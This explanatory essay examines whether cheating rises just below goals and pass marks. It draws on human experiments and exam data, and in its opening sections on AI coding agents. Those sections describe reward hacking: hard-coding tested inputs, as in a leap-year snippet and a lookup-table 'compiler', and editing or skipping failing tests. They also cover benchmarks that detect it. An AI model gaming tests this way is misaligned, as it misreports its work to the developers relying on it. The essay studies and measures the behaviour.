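# Cheating just below goals and pass marks, in people and in AI coding agents

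## What does it mean for cheating to cluster just below a cutoff?

Many rewards depend on reaching a cutoff, such as a sales goal, a pass mark, a profit of zero, or a program passing all of its tests. Psychologists, economists and accounting researchers have asked whether people cheat more when they have narrowly missed a cutoff, and the same question now arises for AI systems that write software. For example, a woman who has a minute to make nine words out of seven letters, and has found eight, could claim that she found nine. Similarly, a coding agent, which is a language model that reads, edits and runs code on its own, might write a program that passes 19 of its 20 tests. It could then alter the test that failed so that the program passes.

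Both have missed a *cutoff*, a score such as a goal, target or pass mark at which the reward or verdict changes abruptly. The *shortfall* is the distance between the true result and the cutoff, which is one word in the woman's case and one test in the other. A *near miss* is a failure with a small shortfall, though what counts as small is a matter of judgment in each setting. The temptation to cheat is clearest under an *all-or-nothing reward*, which pays in full at the cutoff and nothing below it. In the anagram experiment on which the woman's case is modelled, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004, *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*) offered some participants $2 for every round with nine words and nothing for a round with eight.

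Coding agents are trained under the same arrangement. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward as the standard recipe for software agents. Each test counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the reward is the product of all the results, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none. If the reward were the pass rate instead, that program would get 0.95, and passing the last test would add 0.05, like any other test, so there would be no jump at the end.

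The size of a shortfall doesn't always show how close a person or agent is to succeeding, and it is a less reliable guide for agents. Xu and colleagues point out that one requirement may have a single hard test while another has a hundred trivial ones. Many tests in a real software project also check features that worked before the agent started. An agent that has fixed nothing could therefore pass 19 out of 20 tests, with the one failing test covering the entire job. A student one mark below a pass mark, by contrast, usually needs to improve only a little to pass.

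### Cheating on a test suite

A *test suite* is the set of automatic checks that a program must pass. It can only sample the behaviour that the developer wants. Suppose an agent has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Its function returns "yes" whenever the year divides by four, which passes 19 tests. The twentieth test uses the year 1900, which divides by four but was not a leap year, because century years count only if they divide by 400. The agent then adds the middle line below.

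```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900: return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

All 20 tests now pass, but the function is still wrong for 1800 and 2100. This is *special-casing*, which means writing code that returns the expected answer for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. *Test editing* would instead change, skip or weaken the check on 1900 so that the faulty code passed. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at the task it was meant to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger case of special-casing, in which an agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of memorized test inputs.

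The usual way to catch this is with *held-out tests*, which check the same requirements but are hidden from the agent. A held-out test on the year 2100 would expose the function above. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, the held-out set is a random 30 percent of each problem's original tests, up to ten, and nobody tells the agent that they exist. Zhao and colleagues instead use visible tests that check each feature of a program separately and held-out tests that combine the features, for instance in a database query that needs several commands at once.

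A program that passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones may just be a poor program. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates, but that difference also appears when an agent builds every feature properly and then fails to make them work together. It would be a stretch to call that cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It instructs its automatic judge to count branches that detect particular test inputs and return stored answers as a hack, and to exempt any ordinary implementation, "even if wrong or incomplete". This narrower sense of cheating is the one that matters for near misses. It describes what the agent did to the code or the tests and implies nothing about feeling or intent.

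Definitions still differ at the edges, and the differences change the counts:

- Reading the test files is not a hack in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), but any edit to them is, whether or not the edit helped the code to pass.
- Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, count only attempts that end with the tests passing. An agent that tampers with a test and still fails would not appear in their figures.
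- The taxonomy in *FrogNano* (2026) includes "skip" markers that an agent adds to a project's existing tests and leaves out those in scratch tests that the agent wrote to reproduce a bug.
- *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a broader category, which takes in changes to stored reference outputs as well as to the tests themselves.

### The cheating rate and the number of cheats

"Cheating clusters just below the cutoff" can mean two things, which people often confuse. The *cheating rate* is the share of those with a given shortfall who cheat to cross the cutoff. The rate claim is that this share rises as the shortfall shrinks. The count claim is only that most of those who cheat started just below the cutoff. The count claim can be true even if being close makes nobody more likely to cheat, because most of those who missed the cutoff may have missed it narrowly.

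Suppose 300 people finish an exam one point short of the pass mark, 50 finish ten points short, and 10 percent of each group cheat. That gives 30 cheats from the first group and 5 from the second. In this example, being closer to the pass mark does not make people more likely to cheat. But an investigator who sees only the 35 cheats finds that 86 percent of them were near misses, and may well conclude that near misses tempt people to cheat.

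The ratio of cheating cases near the cutoff to cases far from it equals the ratio of people in the two groups multiplied by the ratio of their cheating rates. With 300 people near the cutoff, 50 far from it, and equal rates, that is 6 × 1 = 6. Even if being close made people somewhat less likely to cheat, most cases would still come from near the cutoff.

| Cheating rate, one point short (300 people) | Cheating rate, ten points short (50 people) | Cheats from one point short | Cheats from ten points short |
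|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30 | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 60 | 2 |

Near misses account for most of the cheating in every row, but people just short of the cutoff are more likely to cheat than people further below it only in the bottom row. In the middle row, people ten points short are four times as likely to cheat as people one point short.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the Regents exams, the exit exams of New York's high schools, which teachers at the student's own school used to grade. Teachers inflated scores more often for Black and Hispanic students, students with lower earlier scores and students with worse behavioural records. These gaps largely disappeared when Dee and colleagues compared only students who scored near a cutoff. This suggests that the gaps arose mostly because students from these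 groups were more likely to score near a cutoff, rather than because teachers treated the groups differently.

By the same study's estimate, teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff between 2004 and 2010. Those inflated scores made up about 6 percent of all tests taken. How common the practice appears therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured against the scores just below a cutoff or against all tests.

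The number of people near a cutoff depends largely on where it is set. A pass mark in the middle of the range of scores leaves many people just below it. Schweitzer and colleagues set their nine-word goal at the 90th percentile of a pilot group, which leaves most people well short. Coding agents' scores are probably concentrated near the top. Xu and colleagues found that nearly all the programs they sampled on their training tasks passed most of the tests. Failed programs must then often be only a few tests short, so a list of cheating agents would include many near misses even if the number of failing tests had no effect on whether an agent cheated.

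### Lawful ways over the line

People who have just missed a cutoff, or can see that they are about to, have honest ways of crossing it. These produce much the same pattern in the results as cheating.

Extra effort is the most obvious way to get past a nearby cutoff. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined more than nine million marathon finishing times and found that 51.4 percent more runners finished in the minute just under three hours than in the minute just over. Prizes and qualifying times do not explain the difference. It comes partly from pacing over the whole race and partly from the last 2.195 kilometres, where runners on course to finish just inside a round number were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down. Pope and Simonsohn (2011), in *Round Numbers as Goals*, found similar behaviour among professional baseball players,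 who try to end the season with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below. For the leap-year agent, extra effort would mean going back and writing the rule about centuries.

Retakes can also leave too few scores just below a cutoff without any cheating. In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith studied the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Students whose first score fell just below a multiple of 100 were on average one percentage point more likely to retake the exam than students at or just above it, and at the highest such threshold the difference was 12 percentage points. Retaking is allowed, and it can help, since nearly three-quarters of the colleges that use SAT scores say that they consider only a student's best result. A file containing only best scores will therefore show too few students just below the round numbers.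 Dee and colleagues guarded against this by using each student's first attempt in each subject, and their results hardly changed when they included the retakes. An agent that fails its tests, reads the error messages and submits again is doing something similar if the rules allow it, as they did in the study by Zhong and colleagues, which permitted up to ten submissions per run.

Permitted discretion is the hardest of these to tell apart from cheating. During the years that Dee and colleagues studied, the grading rules required a second scoring of every maths and science exam that scored between 60 and 64, just under the cutoff of 65, with different teachers rating the open questions. Principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54, just under the other cutoff of 55. A teacher who rereads an answer and finds a point that a colleague overlooked is following the rules. But this procedure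 corrects only the mistakes that left a student just below the line, not those that put a student just above it, so even honest graders would still move some scores across. A teacher who awards the extra point because the student needs it is cheating, but the final score is the same in both cases.

Agents have discretion too, since changing tests is an ordinary part of programming. If a developer asks for new behaviour, the old tests may need to change. Editing a test becomes cheating when the instructions forbid it, as they did in the study by Zhong and colleagues, or when the edit lets faulty code through. If a test is wrong, the honest course is to report the error to a person and accept the failing result.

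### Which evidence bears on which claim

Testing the count claim requires only a set of confirmed cases of cheating and the true result in each case. Disciplinary records could in principle supply both.

To test the claim about rates, researchers must also count the people who missed the cutoff and stayed honest. They have to know the true result of everyone below the cutoff and whether each person cheated. Field data rarely include both, but laboratory experiments can. Schweitzer and colleagues covertly matched each participant's workbook with that participant's claims, then divided the number of rounds with an *overstatement* (a report of a better result than the one achieved) by the number of rounds in which the participant had missed the goal.

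A *pile-up*, which economists call bunching, means more results at or just above a cutoff, and fewer just below it, than a smooth distribution would have. Researchers estimate a *smooth baseline*, the distribution of results had there been no cutoff, and treat the excess as results that moved across the line. A pile-up is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the excess includes results that moved by legitimate means. Marathon times, for example, have a large pile-up that honest running accounts for. If legitimate routes can be ruled out, researchers can also use the baseline to estimate how many results would have landed just below the line, and so the rate of cheating among near misses. The Regents exam figure of more than 40 percent is such a rate. There is no matching figure for students 20 points short, so it can't show on its own that cheating is more common among near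 misses than among students further below the cutoff.

Even if measurements at several distances from the cutoff show that cheating is more common near it, closeness might not be the cause. People who miss by one point are generally better at the task than people who miss by ten, and they may differ in other ways that affect honesty. Agents that reach 19 out of 20 have often had easier assignments. Comparing the same person across rounds removes some of these differences, and assigning the shortfall at random would remove more.

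Coding agents should be good subjects for such work, because a log can record every test run and every edit, including how many tests were failing just before an agent edited the test file. But the tasks have to let that number vary. In the "one-off" tasks of *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues changed the expected answer in a single test so that it contradicted the written instructions. A program that correctly follows the instructions therefore always fails exactly one test. The benchmark can measure how often agents cheat when they are one test short, but it has no matching tasks in which honest work fails five or ten tests.

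## Do people lie more when they have only just missed a goal?

In the best-known test of whether near misses lead to lying, an anagram experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, false claims were most common among people one word short of their goal. A later experiment with the same task found the same pattern. Two experiments that randomly assigned how far people fell short did not clearly find it, though they had a serious measurement problem.

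### The anagram experiment

Schweitzer and colleagues recruited 154 undergraduates for seven one-minute rounds of making words from seven letters. The researchers divided the students at random into three groups:

- The do-your-best group (57 students) had no goal and received $10.
- The goal-only group (44 students) had a goal of nine words a round and received the same $10 however they did.
- The paid group (53 students) had the same goal and earned $2 for every round in which they met it.

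Afterwards the students marked their own work, with Scrabble dictionaries and plenty of time. For each round, they ticked a box to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. The do-your-best group answered the same question, although they had no goal of nine words.

Cheating looked safe to the students. The researchers left the room during the marking, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. Students in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope of fourteen $1 bills and handed back the rest. But the workbook ended with an extra round in which each student had a different set of letters. Those letters also appeared on the answer sheet, so the researchers could match the two without learning anyone's name.

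The average overstatement score, or share of missed rounds falsely claimed as successes, was 0.03 in the do-your-best group, 0.08 in the goal-only group and 0.13 in the paid group. Both groups with a goal scored significantly higher than the do-your-best group, but the difference between the goal-only and paid groups could easily have been due to chance. Most students never made a false claim, including 70 percent of those in the paid group.

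An earlier account of the same experiment, *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002), reports 59 false claims, 30 of them from rounds with exactly eight valid words. These figures alone show only that more false claims came from near misses than from rounds that ended further from the goal. To tell whether people were more likely to lie after a near miss, we would also need to know how many rounds ended at each distance from the goal.

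| Group | False claims with eight valid words | False claims with seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) | 5 of about 324 rounds (1.5%) |
| Goal only | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) | 4 of about 239 rounds (1.7%) |
| Goal with pay | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) | 20 of about 248 rounds (8%) |

In the paid group, students who were one word short of the goal made a false claim about half the time, compared with about one time in twelve when they were further away. The figures for eight words come directly from the two papers. Those in the last column are approximate because they were reconstructed from the papers' totals and percentages.

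Because these figures mix different people, Schweitzer and colleagues also compared each student's honestly reported misses with the same student's false claims. For example, a student who admitted missing the goal with four, five and six valid words, but claimed to have met it with eight, would average five words in the honest rounds and eight in the false one. Across the two groups with goals, the averages were 5.00 valid words in honestly reported misses and 7.46 in overstated ones. If the size of the shortfall did not affect whether students lied, the two averages should have been about equal, however many near misses there were. The difference is therefore evidence that students lied at a higher rate when they had missed by less.

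This result comes from just 22 people, however, because only students with at least one honest miss and at least one false claim had both averages. Of the other 75 students with goals, 71 never made a false claim and four made one every time they missed. The result therefore applies to people who sometimes overstate, and can't show whether a near miss tempts people who are otherwise honest.

### Lies or honest miscounts?

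A false claim can be an honest mistake. Suppose the goal is nine words and a student writes down nine, but misspells one. The student has eight valid words but may count nine. A student with four valid words would have to make five such mistakes to wrongly claim nine. A student who mistook five valid words for six would still tick the correct box, because the answer sheet recorded only whether students had reached nine. Honest miscounting would therefore produce false claims mainly just below the goal, which is also where temptation is supposed to produce them.

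Students in the do-your-best group had no goal to miss and no money to gain, yet they wrongly claimed nine words in 15 percent of the rounds in which they had eight, and in under 2 percent of the rounds in which they had fewer. That is a proportionally steeper rise than in the paid group. A sharp rise in false claims just below nine words is therefore not enough to show that a goal tempted anyone.

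Better evidence comes from how far the other two groups exceeded the do-your-best group. If all three groups miscounted equally often, honest mistakes account for about 15 points of the paid group's 48 percent rate of false claims at eight words, leaving 34 points after rounding. At seven words or fewer, the same subtraction leaves only 6 or 7 points. For the goal-only group, it leaves about 20 points at eight words and almost nothing below that. So there seems to be a near-miss effect beyond honest mistakes, but the samples are small. The do-your-best group made only 4 false claims in 27 rounds at eight words, so the true rate of miscounting there could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 32 percent. At the top of that range, miscounting would explain nearly all of the goal-only group's false claims at eight words.

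The groups also may not have miscounted equally often. Students with goals had workbooks with numbers and boxes on the first nine lines of each page. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that this made miscounting unlikely. The layout made it easy to see whether all nine lines were full, but it didn't help students judge whether the ninth word was valid. A student trying to reach nine also had more reason to fill the last box with a doubtful word.

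The researchers also checked for mistakes in the opposite direction. A student who made nine valid words but reported fewer had nothing to gain, so these understatements should reflect carelessness alone. In the 2002 account by Schweitzer and colleagues, students understated an average of 3.5% of their successful rounds in the do-your-best group, none in the goal-only group and 2.5% in the paid group. Overstatements were about as common as understatements in the do-your-best group but clearly more common in the other two, which suggests that carelessness was not the whole explanation. The main results hardly changed when the researchers left out every student who had understated a result.

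This check is less convincing because students may be more likely to overcount by mistake than to undercount. They can overcount by overlooking a misspelling, but to undercount they have to reject a valid word or lose track. The understatement scores also come from few rounds, since the goal-only group reached nine words only about 40 times in 308 attempts.

The amounts students took are harder to interpret. Anyone in the paid group could have kept all $14, but only one student took more than they had claimed to earn, and only by $1. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that making a false claim helped students justify taking money they had not earned. That may be right, but a student who had honestly miscounted would also have taken exactly the amount claimed.

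A later experiment dealt with miscounting more directly. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon gave the same kind of anagram task to 158 business and economics students in Canada. They paid one group of 56 $3.60 for every round with at least nine words, and put the others on different pay schemes. Before students reported their results, another student marked each workbook using a dictionary and a list of correct words. The students then got their workbooks back and could correct the marker's mistakes before reporting a total. A student who had honestly missed a misspelling would usually find it marked as wrong.

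Cadsby and colleagues' estimate implies that each additional missing word cut the odds of a false claim to a little under a quarter of what they had been, after allowing for some students being more inclined to cheat than others. They then looked only at rounds in which the marker had correctly found fewer than nine words, so a student who claimed nine had to overrule the marker. The effect was stronger in these rounds, with each additional missing word cutting the odds to about 15 percent of their previous level. Both results were statistically significant.

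This is the best evidence that the near-miss pattern includes deliberate lies, but it doesn't rule out that some students sincerely believed their words were valid. Students earned no money from about a quarter of the extra words they claimed against the marker's correct judgment. Cadsby and colleagues think that some students may have made honest errors, while others may have claimed more than nine words to avoid looking suspicious.

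### Setting the shortfall at random

In both anagram experiments, how far students fell short depended on their own performance. Even for the same student, a round that ends with eight words may differ from one that ends with four in ways that affect honesty. For example, the student may have tried harder, or the letters may have allowed more doubtful words.

Nishioka (2018) ran two experiments for a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior*, and randomly assigned how far students would fall short of a goal. The students played the manager of a stuffed-toy factory and had 75 seconds to assign four employees to four jobs, with the goal of producing 100 boxes of toys in a two-hour shift. They then watched a graph of the factory's output grow for a minute, supposedly as a result of their decisions. Nishioka had fixed the outcome in advance, so the graph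 stopped at 95.5 boxes for half of the students and at 75 for the rest. The screen never displayed the final number, so the students had to read it off the graph's axis and then report it from memory on a slider that ran from 0 to 120.

The first experiment had 121 participants. Students who had narrowly missed the goal overstated their output by an average of about 3.1 boxes, compared with about 0.7 boxes for those who had missed it by a wide margin. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = .07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time). The second experiment had 281 participants and added a chance to win 50 Canadian dollars for anyone who reached the goal. Both groups exaggerated by about 1.7 boxes, with no sign of a difference between them (p = .93).

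Nishioka also varied the shape of the graph, expecting near misses to matter more when output grew steadily or sped up than when it slowed down. In the first experiment, students who narrowly missed the goal after steady progress exaggerated most, by 4.4 boxes on average. In the second experiment, the matching group exaggerated least, by 0.2 boxes. Students whose output sped up before a near miss exaggerated most in that experiment, but not significantly more than the other groups. Nishioka nevertheless concludes that a near miss leads to more lying when progress has been steady or accelerating. That seems too strong, because the result for steady progress reversed between two almost identical experiments.

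These null results are some evidence against the near-miss effect. Random assignment gives the studies an advantage over the anagram experiments, and the second study was fairly large. The thesis is unpublished, so no journal's reviewers have vetted it. But null results are often harder to publish, so leaving out such work would bias the evidence towards positive findings.

A bigger problem is that students may have misread the graph instead of lying about it, as Nishioka acknowledges. A line that stops at 95.5 is easy to remember as 97 or 94, and errors like that make a small amount of lying hard to detect. Nishioka suggests testing how accurately people report the graphs when they have no reason to lie.

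Even perfectly accurate readings would leave a further difficulty. Nishioka compared how much students exaggerated on average, whereas the near-miss claim is about how many people falsely claim to have reached the goal. A student at 95.5 boxes has to add only 4.5 to reach 100, while a student at 75 has to add 25. Suppose that 25 percent of the first group lied and claimed exactly 100, that 4.5 percent of the second group did the same, and that everyone else told the truth. Both groups would then exaggerate by the same average amount:

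0.25 × 4.5 = 0.045 × 25 = 1.125 boxes.

The near-miss group would be more than five times as likely to cheat, yet the averages would show no difference. The second experiment is therefore good evidence against a large difference in average exaggeration, but it provides little evidence about the cheating rate. Counting the students in each group who claimed 100 boxes or more would be much more informative, and the original data should make this possible.

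The task may also have been a poor test because it gave students little temptation to lie. They were reporting the output of a simulated factory, which may have felt less like their own achievement than a list of words they had thought of themselves would have. The first experiment also offered no money for reaching the goal, although Nishioka told students that the exercise predicted job performance.

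### Is a goal enough without money?

The goal-only group is the most surprising part of the original experiment, because those students, if they lied, gained only the satisfaction of reporting a success. The evidence that they lied is weaker than the experiment's other evidence. About 23 percent of them made at least one false claim, compared with about 11 percent of the do-your-best group. In 2002, Schweitzer and colleagues called this difference only marginally significant (p = .096). In their 2004 paper, the p-value for the same comparison is .048, just under the usual limit of .05, because they switched to a one-sided test. Such a test considers only differences in the predicted direction, which roughly halves the p-value. The choice is defensible when researchers have a clear prediction, but a result that depends on it is fragile.

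In newer work, *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, revised June 2026), Chao and Larkin used an experiment to separate the effects of a target, a comparison with other people, and pay. They found minimal cheating with a target alone, but cheating increased substantially when they added a comparison with others or raised the pay for each additional unit of performance.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Schweitzer and colleagues told the goal-only group that many students in earlier studies had managed nine or more words a round, although only about a tenth of the pilot group had done so. Students with eight words therefore had reason to think that they had fallen behind their peers. The prospect of looking worse than other students may have tempted them more than the goal of nine itself did.

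In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave some participants goals that stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell over several rounds, and told others to do their best. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the participants were 159 undergraduates working for money, and more of them cheated when goals were high, especially when several high goals came in a row. Welsh and Ordóñez attribute this to self-control gradually wearing down.

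That explanation can't account for the near-miss pattern in the anagram experiment, because the students made all their claims in one sitting after the last round. They were no more worn down when reporting a round with eight words than one with four. In addition, Welsh and Ordóñez studied the height of the goal rather than people's distance from it. A higher goal leaves more people short of it, so the number of cheats can rise even if the cheating rate at each distance stays the same.

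Follow-up studies have given mixed support to the idea that high goals cause cheating. *Immoral goals* (Ordóñez and Welsh, 2015), a review of the field, describes the effect of goals on unethical behaviour as powerful. But Welsh's 2014 dissertation, *Extending the Self-Regulatory Model Linking High Goals and Unethical Behavior*, which Ordóñez supervised, tested an expanded version of the self-control explanation and generally found no support for it. *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (Keith, 2018) repeated and extended an American experiment on goals with 101 participants, who had consistently high goals, had rising goals, or simply did their best. It did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour, although people with rising goals thought them less fair and felt less committed to them.

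### How strong is the laboratory case?

The near-miss effect does not appear to have had a preregistered direct replication, in which researchers publish their plan in advance and then repeat the original experiment as closely as possible. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 direct replications of a different cheating experiment, which tested whether recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating. Those replications had 5,786 participants in total, while the anagram experiment had 154 and used only 22 of them in its central comparison.

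The study by Cadsby and colleagues comes closest to an independent replication. It used the same task and the same nine-word goal, with a new team, new participants and a better check on miscounting. Most other studies vary the goal but don't control how far people fall short of it. For instance, in *Susceptibility to the ‘dark side’ of goal-setting*, Niven and Healy randomly gave working adults either a specific goal or a vague one. Nishioka's experiments appear to be the only ones that randomly assign people to miss a goal narrowly or widely and then give them a chance to lie.

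People expect near misses to lead to lying. In their 2002 paper, Schweitzer and colleagues also asked people to compare two salespeople who had missed a goal that carried a reward. Sixty-two percent thought the one closer to the goal was more likely to lie to a customer, and 2 percent chose the one further away. The result was similar when the goal carried no reward. These answers show only what people expect, so they don't establish that near misses lead to more lying.

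Laboratory evidence that narrowly missing a goal is correlated with lying is fairly good, but evidence that it causes lying is weak. On this one task, people who narrowly miss a paid goal make false claims more often than people who miss it by more, and honest miscounting probably does not explain all of the difference. It is still unclear whether the same person would be more likely to lie if the goal were closer.

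Researchers could test this by keeping the anagram task but announcing the goal only after the round, and choosing it at random. A student who had made seven words would then learn that the goal was either eight or twelve. Students with the same number of words would fall short by different amounts purely by chance, and the researchers could count how many in each group claimed to have reached the goal. A marker would still have to check the words first, as in the Canadian experiment, because one honest mistake could turn seven words into eight.

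## Why might a small shortfall tempt more than a large one?

A simple model treats a false claim as a bargain. Suppose that someone who has missed a goal can lie to collect a reward, B. Lying at all has a fixed moral cost, f, and each unit of the shortfall, d, adds a further cost, k, because the lie has to be bigger. The person cheats if

B > f + k × d.

Schweitzer and colleagues reason similarly but without a formula. They assume that people weigh the benefits of a false claim, including the satisfaction of having "reached" the goal, against drawbacks such as thinking less of themselves.

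Lying bothers some people more than others. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) describes people who never lie, people who lie whenever it pays, and people who start to lie once the reward is large enough. Suppose f is spread evenly from $0 to $4 across a large group, with B at $2 and k at $0.50. If everyone is one unit short of the goal, those whose f is below $1.50 cheat, which is 37.5 percent of the group. The cheating rate falls to 25 percent at two units, 12.5 percent at three and zero at four. If k is zero, everyone whose f is below $2 cheats, so the rate is 50 percent at every shortfall.

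The value of k also affects what a single person does. If k is $0.50, someone whose f is $0.60 will lie after missing by one or two units, but not after missing by three. If k is zero, the same person will lie after every miss. In the anagram experiment, of the 26 students with goals who made a false claim, only four did so after every miss, which suggests that k is above zero. But f might also have varied from round to round as the letters changed.

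Cheats may also get caught. Suppose a cheat who gets caught loses the $2 reward and pays a $3 fine, a total of $5. Each 10 percentage points of detection risk then costs the cheat 50 cents on average.

| Version of the model | 1 unit short | 2 units short | 3 units short | 4 units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cost of 50 cents per unit, no detection | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| No moral cost per unit, no detection | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
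| No moral cost per unit, 10% risk at every distance | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No moral cost per unit, 10% risk for each unit | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

A constant risk of being caught lowers the cheating rate equally at every distance from the goal, so it can't explain why near misses would be more tempting. A risk that grows with the size of the lie could explain it, and in this example it gives exactly the same cheating rates as a moral cost of 50 cents per unit. We therefore can't tell from the rates alone whether people dislike telling big lies or expect to be caught if they do. A coding agent might produce the same rates because of habits it acquired in training, without having a conscience or fearing punishment.

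### Small lies are easier to justify

Schweitzer and colleagues expected more lying after near misses partly because people find small lies easier to excuse. They relied on earlier experiments in which people exaggerated private information more when it was vague, even when they stood to gain or lose the same by exaggerating. This is only indirect support, because those experiments varied how vague the information was, not how far people were from a goal.

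In *What lies beneath*, Hilbig and Hessler (2013) tested more directly whether the size of the lie matters. In the usual dice game, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, so a bigger lie also earns a bigger undeserved payment. People who avoid big lies in that game may just worry that a big payment looks suspicious. Hilbig and Hessler separated the size of the lie from the size of the payment by running a modified game with 765 anonymous participants, in which only one number won and the winning number varied. Schild, Moshagen and colleagues (2020) report in *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor* that people were more likely to cheat when the winning number was 3 or 4 than when it was 1 or 6.

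The chance of winning honestly is one in six whichever number wins, but the size of the average lie depends on the winning number. If 3 wins, the losing numbers are 1.8 away from it on average, and if 1 wins, they are 3 away. Under the cost model, with the figures used above, 27.5 percent of losers cheat when 3 wins and 15 percent when 1 wins.

This is the best evidence that bigger lies deter people more. The numerical distance seems to matter even though a die has no real near misses. When 3 is the winning number, someone who rolls a 2 is no closer to winning than someone who rolls a 6. One remaining doubt is that 1 and 6 may be more conspicuous answers than 3 and 4.

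However, many people tell big lies. In an experiment reported in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018), participants drew a number at random and earned money according to the number they reported. The most common lie was to report the highest possible number.

The cost model can account for that. If each extra point earns $1 but feels as bad as losing 50 cents, anyone willing to lie at all does best by claiming the top number. But the model does not easily explain the participants who told smaller lies. If each point felt as bad as losing $1.50, no lie would have been worth telling, and if it felt less bad than losing $1, they should have claimed the top number. Perhaps each further point bothered them more than the last, or perhaps they worried about how a top score would look.

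Two results suggest that participants cared about looking honest. Gneezy and colleagues found more of these partial lies when they could not check participants' true numbers than when they could. They also found more when the highest number was unlikely to come up. Claiming a little less can help a liar pass for honest only if the true number is private.

When a reward is all-or-nothing, someone four words short of the goal has to claim all four missing words to earn anything, so even a modest dislike of big lies could keep that person honest.

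### A near miss makes success easy to imagine

Someone who misses a flight by two minutes can imagine having caught it more easily than someone who misses it by two hours. Schweitzer and colleagues use cases like this to argue that people find a narrow failure harder to admit than a wide one. In the model, this would increase the benefit of lying after a near miss, rather than the cost of lying after a large one.

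How close a success seems also depends on how events unfolded. In *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, Kahneman and Varey (1990) distinguish an outcome's disposition, its chance before anything has happened, from its propensity, its chance as events develop. A weak student may have little chance of making nine words at the start of a round but a very good one after finding eight with 20 seconds left.

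*The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility* describes a game that separates this sense of closeness from the final distance. Players win if three coins all match, so every loss leaves them one coin short. If the coins appear one at a time, a player who gets heads, heads and tails can still win until the last coin, but a player who gets heads, tails and heads has lost after two. The researchers predicted that players would see these two losses differently only when the coins appeared in sequence. This game did not involve lying, but Nishioka tried something similar that did, using output graphs of different shapes, and got inconsistent results.

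There is better evidence that people use a success they have seen as an excuse to lie. In *Justified ethicality* (2011), Shalvi, Dana and colleagues asked participants to roll a die under a cup and paid them according to the number they reported. In one version, participants could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. Someone who rolled a 1 and then a 6 had seen the result they wanted, but not on the first roll. The chance of seeing at least one 6 is 42 percent with three rolls and 17 percent with one. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people lie more when they can more easily justify it to themselves.

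This matters for near misses because even people whose first roll was a 1 had the excuse. But the participants had seen the better result, so they did not have to imagine it. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) point out that the participants had also rolled it themselves. A student with eight words has neither seen nor produced a ninth, so the student's excuse should be weaker.

People who have missed by a lot may also find it easy to imagine success. Effron and colleagues note in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (2024) that imagining what might have happened takes less work than collecting facts, and that nobody can rerun history to check. A student who made only four words can always say that better letters would have made the difference. A near miss may make success more vivid, but it isn't clear how much that adds to the temptation when people can invent excuses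 so easily.

### Falling short feels like a loss

A goal can also change how people feel about their result by giving them something to compare it with. Heath, Larrick and Wu argued this in 1999 in *Goals as reference points*, which Schweitzer and colleagues cite. A student with a goal of nine words may experience eight as a loss of one instead of a gain of eight. According to the theory, losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

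A good explanation of why people work harder near a goal is that each unit of progress relieves more pain the closer they get. Suppose the pain of a shortfall, in dollars, is the square root of the number of units missing. Moving from nine units short to eight relieves 17 cents' worth of pain, while moving from one unit short to zero relieves a dollar's worth. A marathon runner on pace to finish just over her three-hour goal therefore has a strong reason to speed up.

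The sense of loss is a poor explanation of why people lie more after a near miss. A false claim of success covers the whole shortfall at once, so it relieves $1 of pain for someone one unit short and $3 for someone nine units short. The sense of loss should therefore tempt people more when they are further from the goal.

When we add the relief to the $2 reward in the cost model, cheating falls with distance only because bigger lies cost more. If k, the cost per unit of lying, is zero, the cheating rate rises from 75 percent at one unit short to 100 percent at four. If k is 50 cents, the rate falls from 62.5 percent at one unit short to 50 percent at four and 12.5 percent at nine.

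People may instead get the same satisfaction from reaching a goal no matter how far short they would otherwise have fallen. This would help explain why some people lie about goals that carry no monetary reward, but it would increase the temptation by the same amount however large the shortfall.

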